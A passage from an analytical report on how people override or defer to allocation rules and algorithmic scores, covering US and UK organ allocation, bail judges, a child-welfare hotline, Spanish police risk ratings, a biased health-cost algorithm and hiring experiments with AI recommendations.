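| Had not yet started dialysis | 10% | 17% |
| Private insurance | 23% | 29% |
| College degree | 26% | 30% |
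| Black | 40% | 32% |
| Women | 43% | 34% |

Any departure from the list would produce part of this pattern. American kidney allocation relies heavily on time since starting dialysis, so people further down the list have usually spent less time on dialysis. The rules also favour patients with antibodies against most donors, and more of these patients are women because pregnancy can cause these antibodies.

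No rule gives priority to patients with private insurance or a degree. Surgeons may have favoured particular patients, but they may also have looked for someone who was healthy, had complete test results and could reach the hospital within hours. Better-off patients are more likely to meet those conditions. A surgeon could therefore unintentionally widen a social inequality by choosing the patient who was easiest to transplant that night.

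### The federal crackdown

Accounts also differed on whether procurement organisations could skip patients at all. Anagnostides and colleagues describe official policy as allowing it when delay might ruin an organ. The US health department told OPTN that the federal rule on wasted organs gives that power to transplant centres, not procurement organisations. In its view, even centres may use the rule only for organs that would otherwise go to waste.

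In 2025 HRSA had OPTN define the practice and draft a plan to reduce it, and on 27 August HHS, the health department, launched a public dashboard tracking skipped patients. HRSA also planned to require anyone using the "other" code to document a justification. *The New York Times* reported in January 2026 that skipping had fallen by more than half. Anagnostides and colleagues, who cite the newspaper, put the rate at 20% in 2024 and 9% by early 2026.

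This sudden fall also tests the defence. If skipping had been saving many organs, the share going unused should have risen when the organisations skipped less. But the Kidney Transplant Collaborative (2026), a non-profit group, reported that the share of kidneys discarded fell in 2025.

But the supply of kidneys also changed in 2025. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that donations from deceased donors fell for the first time in over a decade, amid signs of public mistrust. Surgeons performed 116 fewer kidney transplants than in 2024, though transplants from living donors rose. If procurement organisations recovered fewer doubtful kidneys, the discard rate could have fallen regardless of any change in skipping. The 2025 figures therefore don't support the claim that skipping prevented waste on a large scale, but they don't rule out that it saved some organs.

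A stronger test would compare the procurement organisations that cut skipping most with those that cut it least. HRSA has designed compliance reports that would help, because they track each organisation's skipping and its unused organs, including organs wasted after it followed the list.

Placing organs faster doesn't require private discretion. By September 2025 the UK agency had "fast-tracked" 2,006 livers under the national scheme, offering them to every centre at once after earlier refusals. Surgeons had transplanted 777 of them. In 2024/25 these livers were used in 100 of the 415 planned adult transplants from brain-dead donors, or about 24%. That is more than the share of American transplants that involved skipping in 2024, but in the UK a published rule sets out when fast-tracking begins.

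The US has many more centres, so Ashlagi and Roth suggest contacting a few at a time and giving the organ to the highest-ranked patient whose centre accepts. This would save staff time while keeping the order of priority among patients whose centres accept. *Fixing a Mismatch* proposes offering older kidneys first to older patients nearby, so that the ranking would match what many surgeons already want. Both changes would make a common override part of the rule, so patients could see it and object.

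### Exceptions and appeals

A doctor who asks for an exception has to explain why the usual rules don't suit her patient. In the UK, the National Appeals Panel considers people who don't meet the criteria for joining the liver list. Each of the seven adult transplant centres except the one making the request has a vote, and approval takes four votes. One ground the panel may consider is a very poor quality of life that a transplant should improve, which the benefit score leaves out.

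The panel received 149 appeals between 2011 and 2020. It approved 128 (86%) and declined 19, and doctors withdrew two. Most of the refusals involved cancers with a poor outlook. Centres choose which cases to send and the chair screens them first, so the high approval rate doesn't mean that the panel approves almost anything. Appeals are also a small part of the system, at about 15 a year compared with roughly 1,200 new registrations.

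Approval puts a patient on the list without raising her position on it. Of the 118 adults whose appeals succeeded, 95 had a transplant and at least 12 died or became too ill while waiting. The main exception is super-urgent status, which the panel approved in 52 of 56 adult requests. Nearly all of those patients joined the list at the front. Neither kind of approval helps a young patient who is already on the list with a low benefit score.

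In the United States, exceptions for liver patients do change the ranking, because a national review board can grant extra MELD points at a doctor's request. This gives doctors more power to correct a score that understates a patient's illness, but each successful request pushes down other patients, whose doctors take no part in the case. Extra points for liver cancer gave men an advantage, which shows how reasonable decisions about individuals can add up to an unfair pattern.

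### What the overrides reveal about motive

The timing of the increase in skipped patients suggests practical reasons, though skipping could also express an ethical view, such as a belief that avoiding waste matters more than respecting the queue. *The impact of simultaneous batch turn downs* notes that researchers have linked the increase to two changes made at about the same time. These were a 2021 rule that kidneys be shared across a circle around the donor hospital, which complicated the search for a recipient, and federal measures for assessing procurement organisations partly by how many organs reached patients.

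These measures reward an organisation for each transplant, whoever receives it. Open offers also save staff many calls. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that an organisation's relationship with a favoured centre could influence where the organ goes. Yu says her group has found recurring partnerships between organisations and centres that aren't always close together. These partnerships could reflect favouritism, but staff may just be calling the surgeons who usually accept offers.

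Joel Adler, a transplant surgeon who worked on the paired study, is more sympathetic in the same interview. He says people under several outside pressures developed informal workarounds, often in good faith. The pressures haven't gone away. Law360's *Organ Procurement Rule Could Spur 'Perverse Incentives'* reports that a Florida judge has cleared the way for a new federal rule meant to remove poorly performing procurement organisations, which are now also under scrutiny for skipping patients.

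Skipping fell quickly after 2024, which suggests that much of it was optional. The fall doesn't settle why people skipped candidates, since someone may give up a sincere conviction when a regulator starts watching. The records contain little information about motives. In the paired study, "other" had become the largest category of refusal reasons by 2024. Parajuli, Leverson and colleagues (2026), in *Recipient Selection and Outcomes After Out‐of‐Sequence Kidney Allocation*, studied transplants of out-of-sequence kidneys at a Wisconsin hospital, but had no standardised data on why those kidneys had left the normal order.

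Doctors can also get around a ranking without an override appearing in the records. The 2018 heart rules gave higher priority to patients on a balloon pump, a temporary device that helps the heart. Anagnostides and colleagues found that the share of transplant patients who had been on one rose from 7.0% to 24.9% after the change. Some of those patients doubtless needed the pump, which carries risks. But if a doctor chose it to move her patient up the list, she was acting out of loyalty to that patient, and the hospital that accepted the heart would still appear to have followed the ranking.

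## Field data from courts, child welfare, policing, health care and hiring

Researchers have counted how often police officers, judges, social workers, doctors and recruiters follow the algorithmic scores they review. Most of these counts show what reviewers decided after seeing a score, but not what they would have decided without it.

### What an override rate leaves out

For any set of cases:

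Observed agreement = agreement that would have happened anyway + deference

If a recommendation sometimes deters reviewers from a decision they would have made alone, one should subtract those cases. Suppose two benefits offices each receive 100 recommendations from the same software and override five.

| | North office | South office |
|---|---|---|
| Staff would have agreed without the software | 95 | 60 |
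| Staff deferred to the software | 0 | 35 |
| Staff overrode the software | 5 | 5 |
| Disagreements that staff acted on | 5 of 5 | 5 of 40 |

Both offices report 95% agreement with the score. Staff in the north overrode the score every time they disagreed with it, while staff in the south deferred to it in seven disagreements out of eight. Deferring isn't always a mistake, since the southern staff may have learned something from the score. But if they deferred because they were busy or afraid of blame, they had much less control than their northern colleagues, and the override rate would not show this.

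Published rates also measure different things. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (Eticas, 2022) examines the software Spanish police use to rate the risk of further violence to a woman who reports her partner. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies bail judges in a large American city. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studies a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) studies recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal.

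| Setting and period | What the rate counts | Rate | Source | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VioGén, Spain (figure from 2014) | Risk ratings that officers changed | 5% | Eticas | New protocol in 2025, still in use |
| Bail, US city, 2016–2020 | Decisions against the recommendation, out of 37,855 cases | 18% | Angelova and colleagues | City suspended the score in March 2020 |
| Same city | Recommendations to detain that judges overrode | 54% | Angelova and colleagues | |
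| Same city | Recommendations to release that judges overrode | 12% | Angelova and colleagues | |
| Allegheny hotline, 2016–2017 | Calls flagged for investigation that staff did not investigate | 34% | De-Arteaga and colleagues | County fixed a fault in the score's inputs |
| Jobindex, Denmark, 2023–2025 | Jobs for which recruiters skipped the recommended list, out of 58,765 | 37% | Kaya and Bogers | |

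The Spanish figure of 95% is the best known and the weakest. Eticas took it from a 2014 publication and describes it both as the share of ratings left unaltered and as the share of officers who left the rating unaltered, which would be different findings. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* gives it as a share of cases. *AI that suggests solutions* (Sanz Gallardo, 2026) still uses it in the present tense and credits it to the Eticas audit, although the figure is 12 years old and describes an earlier version of the system.

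Spain introduced a new protocol in January 2025 through the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025). According to Sanz Gallardo, the reform abolished the "no risk" level and required police to record more about each woman's circumstances. The official bulletin *Estadísticas del Sistema VioGén* (2026) lists four remaining levels, each with compulsory protection measures, so leaving the rating unchanged also determines the minimum protection a woman gets. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprinted *New York Times* investigation, reported that the government had not released comprehensive data on VioGén's effectiveness and had refused an outside audit.

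Even an accurate count of changed ratings could miss some of the officers' influence. Many of the answers the formula uses come from their interviews, so an officer who thinks a woman is in danger might record an ambiguous answer as the more serious one, which would raise the rating without an override.

An override can also make matters worse. In a case that Del Pozo Pérez (2023) describes, the software rated a woman's risk as low, and officers lowered the rating to "not appreciated" without further inquiries. A Spanish court ruled against the Interior Ministry in 2020 for failing to protect her properly.

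In the bail figures, Angelova and colleagues counted a defendant as detained if he stayed in jail, whether the judge had ordered detention or set bail he couldn't pay. They reason that judges use high bail to detain people. But in some of the apparent overrides, the judge may have expected the defendant to raise the money.

### Estimating deference

Researchers can estimate how much Allegheny hotline staff defer to the county's score because staff were already deciding which calls to investigate before the county introduced it in August 2016.

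The score, which runs from 1 to 20, estimates the chance that the agency will later place a child outside the home, or that someone will call about the child again. If the placement score for any child reaches 18, the software flags the call as a "mandatory screen-in". Staff can still decline to investigate, but only with a supervisor's approval.

De-Arteaga and colleagues calculated which calls from before the system's launch would have met its threshold for a flag. Staff had investigated 58% of them. After the launch, they investigated 71% of the calls that met the threshold. In the formula's terms, 58 of those 71 percentage points were agreement that would have happened anyway, and about 13 were deference. Staff had previously declined to investigate 42 of every 100 such calls, so the system changed their decision in roughly three out of ten of those.

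This estimate is rough because a software fault left some calls without the flag they should have had. Staff behaviour could also have changed for other reasons, although the researchers found no change in policy or in the types of call at that time. Staff continued to investigate about 45% of calls, probably because the agency was already investigating as many as it could. The score therefore caused some families to be investigated and others not to be.

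A before-and-after comparison like this can't show whether staff responded to the information in the score or to the instruction attached to it. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* separates the two using a natural experiment in which bail judges received an explicit recommendation in some cases but not in others. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40%. If judges would otherwise have been lenient in 50 of 100 such cases, they would be lenient in 65 to 70 with the recommendation. McKay's *Who decides?* (2025), an account of this research in Kentucky, explains that decisions changed even where the risk predictions did not.

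So the judges were responding to more than the forecast. Albright suggests that a mistake has less serious consequences for a judge when there is a recommendation, because if a released defendant commits a crime, she can point out that she followed the official advice.

Outside pressure can also change how often the same people defer. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before the vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. They returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by released defendants barely changed. The judges were probably protecting themselves from criticism, since their views of which defendants were dangerous are unlikely to have changed for a few weeks and then changed back. An auditor who measured agreement only in those weeks would have overestimated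 how much they trusted the score.

### When rejecting takes more work than accepting

The pretrial officers who prepared reports for the American city's bail judges, like Allegheny's call workers, needed a supervisor's approval to override the algorithm. They overrode it in about 8% of cases, nearly always to recommend detention. The judges could override it for any reason and did so more than twice as often, though they had a different job and different information.

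In Britain, a Home Office tool for immigration cases reportedly requires written reasons only when staff reject its recommendation. Suppose a caseworker disagrees with the tool in 12 cases a day and needs ten minutes to justify each rejection. Rejecting all 12 recommendations would add two hours to her day, so she might reject only those that seem badly wrong. Her records would then suggest that she agreed with the rest.

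Asking reviewers to explain their overrides discourages careless or prejudiced ones and gives the designers evidence of what the score misses. An institution could keep these benefits and reduce the imbalance between overriding and accepting by also asking for reasons in a random sample of acceptances. This would help it distinguish considered agreement from hasty approval.

The extra work can also reflect a value judgment. Allegheny made it harder to dismiss a high-scoring call than to investigate it, which makes sense if missing an abused child is worse than investigating a family unnecessarily. The county made that judgment when it chose the threshold of 18 and the approval rule, and a call worker who weighs the two harms differently has to argue for an exception in each case. Even so, staff declined to investigate a third of flagged calls.

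### Call workers and a faulty score

The fault in Allegheny's software gave researchers data that nobody could ethically have produced in an experiment. Some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so a family with a long history could appear to have none. The displayed score was usually close to the correct one but sometimes far off.

De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had seen. Among calls showing a score between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with around 30% of the others. If staff had simply followed the screen, the two rates would have been similar. Staff also investigated calls that should have been flagged about as often as calls that were, even when the placement score on the screen was more than 12 points too low.

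Staff did less well with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all flagged calls and 57% of those flagged in error. The difference shows they noticed some of the errors, but most wrongly flagged families still faced an investigation. Outside the highest scores, the researchers found no clear sign that staff corrected overestimates.

The corrections seem to have been useful. Among investigated families in the same 11-to-15 range, social workers later offered services to more than half of those whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others.

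The conditions favoured the staff, who heard the call, could look up the original records and had learned the job before the score existed. The screen showed only the final score, which the researchers think may have pushed staff to check the records themselves. The researchers also ask whether people hired after the launch would do as well. If new staff learn from the start which calls "look like" a 17, their unaided judgment may gradually move towards the score, and they would then agree with it more often without deferring to it.

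The study defines an error as a difference between the displayed score and the one the model would have produced with correct data, so staff who corrected errors were restoring the model's own estimate. The data don't show whether anyone objected to the outcomes the model predicted, which were placement outside the home and repeat calls. Both are imperfect measures of harm to a child, because the agency decides on placement and a neighbour or teacher decides whether to call. A worker who thought poor families attracted too many calls could decline to investigate a particular call, but she couldn't stop the score from counting future calls as a sign of risk.

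### Bail judges who departed from the algorithm

The bail study examines overrides made when the software was working normally. Judges received a report with two risk scores from 1 to 6, one for missing a court date and one for a new arrest. The algorithm recommended detention if the new-arrest score was 6, which happened in about 16% of cases. The judges generally decided from the report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes.

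The judges overrode 18% of the algorithm's recommendations, but they detained about 17% of defendants, close to the share the algorithm would have detained. Taken together, their overrides mostly changed which defendants went to jail, with little effect on the total number.

Angelova and colleagues tested whether judges chose better than the algorithm by comparing each judge with it at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 of every 100 defendants, they compared her choices with releasing the 80 who had the lowest risk scores. The judge chose better if fewer of the people she released missed court or were arrested again.

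Some of those low-scoring defendants had stayed in jail, so nobody could observe what they would have done if released. The court's rota assigned judges to similar cases almost at random, and some judges released nearly everyone below a given score. The researchers used the pattern across judges to estimate how much misconduct there would have been if everyone below that score had been released.

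On average, the judges' discretion increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing at random which recommendations to override.

The skilled and unskilled judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates, in similar parts of the score range and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey about setting bail, the skilled judges put more weight on mental health, drug use and a defendant's finances, while the unskilled judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. Unskilled judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing about an unrelated defendant's arrest for a serious violent crime. The skilled judges were much less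 likely to have worked in law enforcement.

This is strong evidence about forecasting, and it seriously weakens the idea that a human check makes predictions more accurate by default. It is weaker evidence about values, because the method deliberately sets aside an important value judgment, which is how much risk justifies jail. A judge who sees the score can still make that judgment by her own values. If she cares more about liberty, she will release more people and accept more misconduct, but as long as she follows the algorithm's order of risk, her measured accuracy will equal the algorithm's.

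The law allows these judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so a judge who releases a single father because his children would go into care is acting outside her mandate. The results were similar for different kinds of misconduct and different groups of defendants, so unusual priorities probably don't explain most of the judges' poor performance.

### Managers who hired against the test

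*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) found a similar pattern in 15 private firms that hired people for routine service work, similar to data entry or call-centre jobs. An online test rated applicants green, yellow or red, and managers could hire whomever they liked. The median worker stayed only 99 days, so the firms wanted people who would last. After the firms introduced the test, new hires stayed about 25% longer.

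For each person a manager hired, the researchers counted one exception for every better-rated applicant left unhired, then divided the total by the largest number possible. For example, a manager with four jobs to fill has five green applicants and five lower-rated yellow ones. If she hires three greens and one yellow, she has made two exceptions, because two greens were left unhired. If she had hired four yellows, she would have made 20, five for each yellow. Her exception rate is therefore 2 out of 20, or 10%, although one in four of her hires was yellow.

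Across 445 managers, the average rate was 22%. Managers with higher rates hired people who left sooner, even after the researchers allowed for differences in the applicants' ratings. If managers had made exceptions only when they knew something useful, the opposite should have happened. The researchers also checked hourly output at some of the firms and found no sign that the managers were accepting shorter stays in exchange for higher productivity.

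The data don't include job offers, so if every green applicant turned a manager down, hiring a yellow one would wrongly count as an exception. An unattractive workplace could produce both more apparent exceptions and quicker departures. The researchers compared managers at the same location to reduce this problem, but managers weren't assigned at random as the bail judges were. In *The Hiring Revolution*, an interview on the website of the consultancy Analysis Group, Hoffman adds that the pattern didn't hold for every manager. He recommends guiding managers' judgment rather than removing it.

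Length of service was also the firms' measure of success. A manager who gave a chance to someone with a poor test result and few other options would look worse if that person left after two months, even though she might still think she had made the right choice.

### Weighing the errors people catch against those they add

The hotline and bail findings seem to support opposite policies, but only the bail study compared people with a score that was working correctly. The same reviewer could do harm when the score works and still be very useful when the database fails.

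Suppose human review causes one extra bad outcome in every 100 ordinary cases but prevents ten in every 100 cases with a faulty score. Review then does more good than harm only if more than one case in 11 has a faulty score. An institution with reliable software might do better to ask reviewers to look for signs of faulty scores, such as a blank history for a family they know well, than to ask for a second opinion on every forecast.

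This calculation applies only when everyone agrees on what counts as a bad outcome. A better test of ethical control is a score that works exactly as its designers intended but predicts the wrong thing.

### Doctors and a score that predicted costs

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined such a score at a large American teaching hospital. The hospital used a commercial algorithm to rank patients for a programme that gave people with complex health problems extra help, including dedicated nurses and additional appointments. It automatically identified patients in the top 3% for enrolment. For the rest of the top 45%, it sent each patient's doctor information about the case and asked the doctor to consider the programme.

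The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the coming year, a convenient target because insurers record costs in detail and sick people usually cost more. But the American health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients have more difficulty getting care. Black patients cost on average $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions.

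The score didn't use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. Yet at the threshold for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. The researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the last Black and white patients enrolled were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically enrolled patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

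Doctors had a chance to correct this, because they saw their own patients and most referrals needed their judgment. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the patients who enrolled with several simulated groups of the same size.

| How patients are chosen | Black share of those enrolled | Share of all chronic conditions covered |
|---|---|---|
| At random among patients with similar scores | 18.3% | 3.4% |
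| Actual enrolment, including doctors' decisions | 19.2% | 3.3% |
| Predicted sickest among patients with similar scores | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| Predicted sickest overall, ignoring the cost score | 29.2% | 7.6% |

Within the limits of the score, choosing patients by illness would have raised the Black share by 8.6 percentage points over a random choice. Actual enrolment raised it by 0.9 points, an increase small enough to be due to chance. The people who enrolled also had no more chronic conditions than randomly chosen patients would have had.

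The doctors may have had good reasons that the data don't show. Some patients might have refused the programme, and eligibility rules also affected who could join. But the table suggests that the score didn't prevent better choices, because most of the possible improvement was available by choosing sicker patients from among those with similar scores.

But to make those choices, a doctor would have had to know how ill her patient was compared with hundreds of similarly scored patients she had never met, and to realise that a low score could mean low spending rather than good health. Someone with rule-level control could make the correction much more easily. The researchers trained two new algorithms without using race, one to predict costs and the other to predict chronic conditions. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group with the first and 26.7% with the second.

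### Recruiters who could search beyond the list

Unlike most reviewers of shortlists, the Danish recruiters could ignore the 100 candidates that software recommended for each job and search a database of more than 180,000 CVs instead. They could not see candidates' names, photos or gender.

Kaya and Bogers divided an available woman's chance of being selected by an available man's. A ratio of 1 means equal chances.

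| Who chose the candidates | Ratio of women's chances to men's |
|---|---|
| Software alone (its highest-ranked candidates) | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the recommendations | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who looked at the recommendations, then searched | 0.85 |
| – candidates they took from the recommended list | 0.79 |
| – candidates they found in their own search afterwards | 0.88 |

Recruiters using the software came closest to giving candidates equal chances. The group they chose from its list was more balanced than the software's top candidates, but the list still limited them, and they came closer to parity when they searched outside it. If Jobindex had allowed them to contact only recommended candidates, their choices would have been slightly less balanced than those of recruiters working without the software.

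Kaya and Bogers think that seeing the recommendations may have improved recruiters' later searches. That is possible, but recruiters chose when to use the list, partly based on the industry and how hard the job was to fill. The jobs where they used it may have had more suitable women available. Randomly choosing which jobs get the list would settle this.

The ratio also compares women and men across the whole database, not just those with the same qualifications, so part of the remaining gap could reflect the mix of jobs on offer. Jobindex doesn't know which candidates the employers hired, and an employer could still narrow a choice that Jobindex's recruiters had widened.

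## Controlled experiments on reviewers who see machine recommendations

In an experiment, researchers randomly choose which reviewers or cases get a recommendation, so they can measure what people would have decided without it. If decisions match the machine's advice in 70% of cases when reviewers can't see it and in 76% when they can, about six percentage points of the agreement are due to deference.

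### A randomised trial in a Wisconsin court

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reported the first randomised trial of a risk score for criminal court judges, conducted in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a bail hearing, the judge either released the person on a signed promise to return, called a signature bond, or demanded cash bail. Court staff used the person's age and criminal history to calculate a score called the Public Safety Assessment for every case. They gave the judge the score and a recommendation only if the case number was even.

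In the first 1,891 cases, the judge granted a signature bond 74.8% of the time without the score and 74.4% of the time with it, so the score seemed to have almost no effect on the overall rate. To examine individual cases, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, compared each decision with the recommendation for that case, including those the judge never saw.

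| Decision and recommendation | Judge did not see the score | Judge saw the score |
|---|---|---|
| Both signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Both cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Judge more lenient than the recommendation | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge harsher than the recommendation | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| **Total agreement** | **69.9%** | **75.5%** |

The score made the judge harsher in some cases and more lenient in others, so the totals barely changed. Without the score, the judge would have disagreed with about 30 of every 100 recommendations, and seeing it removed about six of those disagreements. An auditor who saw only the right-hand column might have attributed much more of the agreement to the score.

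The true effect could be somewhat larger. A judge who learned from the printouts which criminal histories produce a high score could have applied that knowledge to the odd-numbered cases too, which would make the two columns more alike.

Seeing the score didn't make the decisions more accurate. Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated that following every recommendation would have produced more mistakes than the judge made, mostly by imposing cash bail on people who would have stayed out of trouble. This doesn't necessarily contradict the study of a large American city in which 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, because that study compared judges and algorithm at the same release rate. The Wisconsin recommendations were stricter than the judge, with cash bail recommended in 36.5% of the cases in the left-hand column and imposed in 25.2%.

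How strict to be is partly a value judgment. Imai and colleagues found that the recommendations were probably too severe unless one considers a new crime or a missed court date much worse than unnecessary bail. The judge mostly kept to a more lenient view. In the early data, the score also seemed to make decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men rated as risky, although it doesn't use gender.

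*Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on risk scores in courts, concludes that the scores have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. The larger effect in Kentucky applied only to borderline cases, where a small influence can change the outcome.

### Choosing job applicants with a racially biased AI

People deferred far more in an online hiring experiment reported in *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025). The paper analysed the choices of 528 Americans who screened CVs for 16 occupations. Half the occupations were well paid, such as construction manager and nurse practitioner, and half were poorly paid, such as housekeeper and usher.

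In each round, a participant had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two of the applicants were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. These four were about equally qualified, and the fifth was clearly unqualified. The researchers signalled race through names and membership of student and heritage associations. Anyone who avoided the unqualified applicant therefore had to choose two people from one racial group and one from the other.

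Participants did the first round without AI, then three more in random order with simulated AI recommendations. One round had neutral advice, which recommended one applicant from each group. Another had severely biased advice, which recommended both applicants from one group and neither from the other. The third had moderately biased advice, which either copied or reversed the racial preferences the researchers had measured in three real language models. Those models favoured white applicants.

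The table shows the estimated chance that a participant chose both white applicants.

| AI advice | Well-paid jobs | Poorly paid jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly favoured white applicants | 90% | 85% |
| Moderately favoured white applicants | 75% | 70% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Moderately favoured non-white applicants | 25% | 23% |
| Strongly favoured non-white applicants | 9% | 14% |

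Without AI or with neutral advice, participants chose white and non-white applicants at similar rates. When the AI recommended only the two white applicants for a well-paid job, 90% of participants chose both. About 49% would have done so anyway, so about four in five of the remaining 51% deferred to the AI. By the same calculation, the Wisconsin judge deferred in about one in five disagreements.

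Participants' opinions of the AI didn't reliably protect them from its bias. Those who called its recommendations poor were still about 45 points less likely to favour white applicants for well-paid jobs when it strongly favoured non-white applicants. Among people who said the advice was unimportant to them, choices shifted by only 4 points on average when a severe bias matched common stereotypes about race and status, but by 49 points when it contradicted those stereotypes. They may have recognised the stereotypical bias and resisted it. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, who found that people relied less on recommendations once they noticed the bias.

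Some participants took an implicit association test before screening the CVs, and others took it afterwards. The test measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status, and some employers use it in bias training. Wilson and colleagues report that taking it first led to 13% more selections of applicants who didn't fit the stereotype, such as Black applicants for well-paid jobs.

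This result is weaker than it sounds. The order of the tasks had a significant effect that depended on the type of job, but none of the direct comparisons behind the 13% figure was significant. The 13% figure is also an average over all the rounds, including those without AI, so it doesn't show that the test made people less likely to follow the machine. Participants' test scores didn't help predict their choices either.

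The main experiment has its own limits. Participants were online workers who received a flat $8.65 for about 25 minutes, and nobody's job depended on their choices. The largest group, 39%, had only a little experience of hiring or managing people. In 345 of 2,300 rounds, participants picked the unqualified applicant, evidently because some were not reading closely, and the researchers discarded those rounds.

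The four good applicants were also so similar that following the AI didn't mean choosing a worse candidate. Participants who couldn't choose between them in four minutes may have used the AI's advice as a tie-breaker. The experiment shows that a biased AI can decide close calls for people who have no strong view of their own, but not that they would have followed its advice to choose a clearly worse applicant.

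### Professionals who knew the AI could discriminate

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 hiring and lending professionals in Italy and Germany for *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025). Earlier, 528 members of the public had added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they decided how much of a loan to repay. Each professional saw 12 pairs of these people and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The professional's pay rose with the number of sums the chosen person had done or the amount they had repaid.

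About a third of the professionals worked without AI. Another third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind they had, and warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The warning didn't lead them to correct it. They followed the generic AI's overall advice as often as others followed the fair AI's. Professionals tended to favour women when working alone, showed no gender preference with the fair AI, and favoured men with the generic AI. The generic AI also made professionals less likely to choose Italians. The effect was larger among Italian professionals, who had shown no bias against their compatriots when working alone. German professionals did have such a bias, and the fair AI didn't remove it.

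But even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time.

Much of the rest depended on the professionals' own preferences. Before making any choices, they had stated how much each characteristic mattered to them and which type of applicant they preferred. These statements predicted their choices about as well with either AI as without one, even though the AI shifted the average choice.

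The professionals therefore kept some ethical control. But some of the value judgments they acted on were preferences for people of their own nationality, a form of discrimination that human oversight is partly meant to prevent. The researchers also interviewed 13 of the participants and found that they generally put their company's interests before their own view of fairness.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues on the same experiment, concludes that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. This reluctance cost them money. Those hiring without AI chose people who had done 59.1 sums on average, no better than a random choice, and those with either AI chose people who had done 59.9. Always following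 the generic AI would have raised the average to 64.8, and always following the fair one to 61.2. The advantage of following the AI may be overstated, because the researchers built the AI from data on the same 528 people and had no separate group to test it on.

Using the fair AI in this task also meant losing 3.6 sums per hire (61.2 rather than 64.8). Whoever chooses the system decides whether keeping gender and nationality out of the recommendation is worth that loss, and the professionals had no say in the decision.

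Deference was strong in one hiring experiment and weak in the other, but the two differ in too many ways to identify the cause. The European participants had professional experience, a financial stake and a warning about bias. They also saw applicants who really differed, with a grade for each characteristic, so they had more grounds for disagreeing with the recommendations.

### When a better AI makes people less careful

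Reviewers may also check less when they think the AI is good. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* gives a simple model of this. A reviewer can follow the AI's advice without effort or work to find the right answer. Suppose she dislikes that work as much as a 10% chance of being wrong. If she is 85% sure the AI's advice is right, she checks it and is right every time. If a better AI leaves her 92% sure, she doesn't check and is right 92% of the time. The better AI makes the final decision worse, although she is slightly better off because she avoids the effort. A perfect AI would remove the problem, so the risk in this model comes from AI that is good but still makes mistakes.

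Dell'Acqua then tested the model in a field experiment with 181 professional recruiters, each of whom reviewed 44 CVs for a software job. They had to judge only the applicants' mathematical ability, which an international skills survey had already measured. Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters perfect AI, good AI, weaker AI or no AI, and they knew which kind they had.

Recruiters with better AI judged applicants less accurately than those with weaker AI. Those with the weaker AI spent longer on each CV, were less likely to accept the recommendation automatically, and improved as they went along. The effect came from experienced recruiters, who gained most from the weaker AI but did worse than inexperienced recruiters with the better AI. Hospitals and employers often assign their most experienced staff to check a machine, but this result suggests that experience alone won't keep them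 alert.

A reviewer who stops reading the files also stops noticing what the score leaves out. For example, a doctor who no longer reads a patient's file can't object that the formula ignores the patient's quality of life. Dell'Acqua's experiment couldn't measure this effect because its recruiters had only one quality to judge.

The quality of an AI affects how closely people check its work, and their attitudes to AI seem to matter too. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had surveyed the participants' attitudes to AI at least a week earlier, and these attitudes predicted performance better than age, education or other demographic factors did. Sceptics caught more errors than enthusiasts. Reviewers in two offices with identical software could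 therefore defer to it at very different rates, depending on whom each office hired.

### Changing the order of the list

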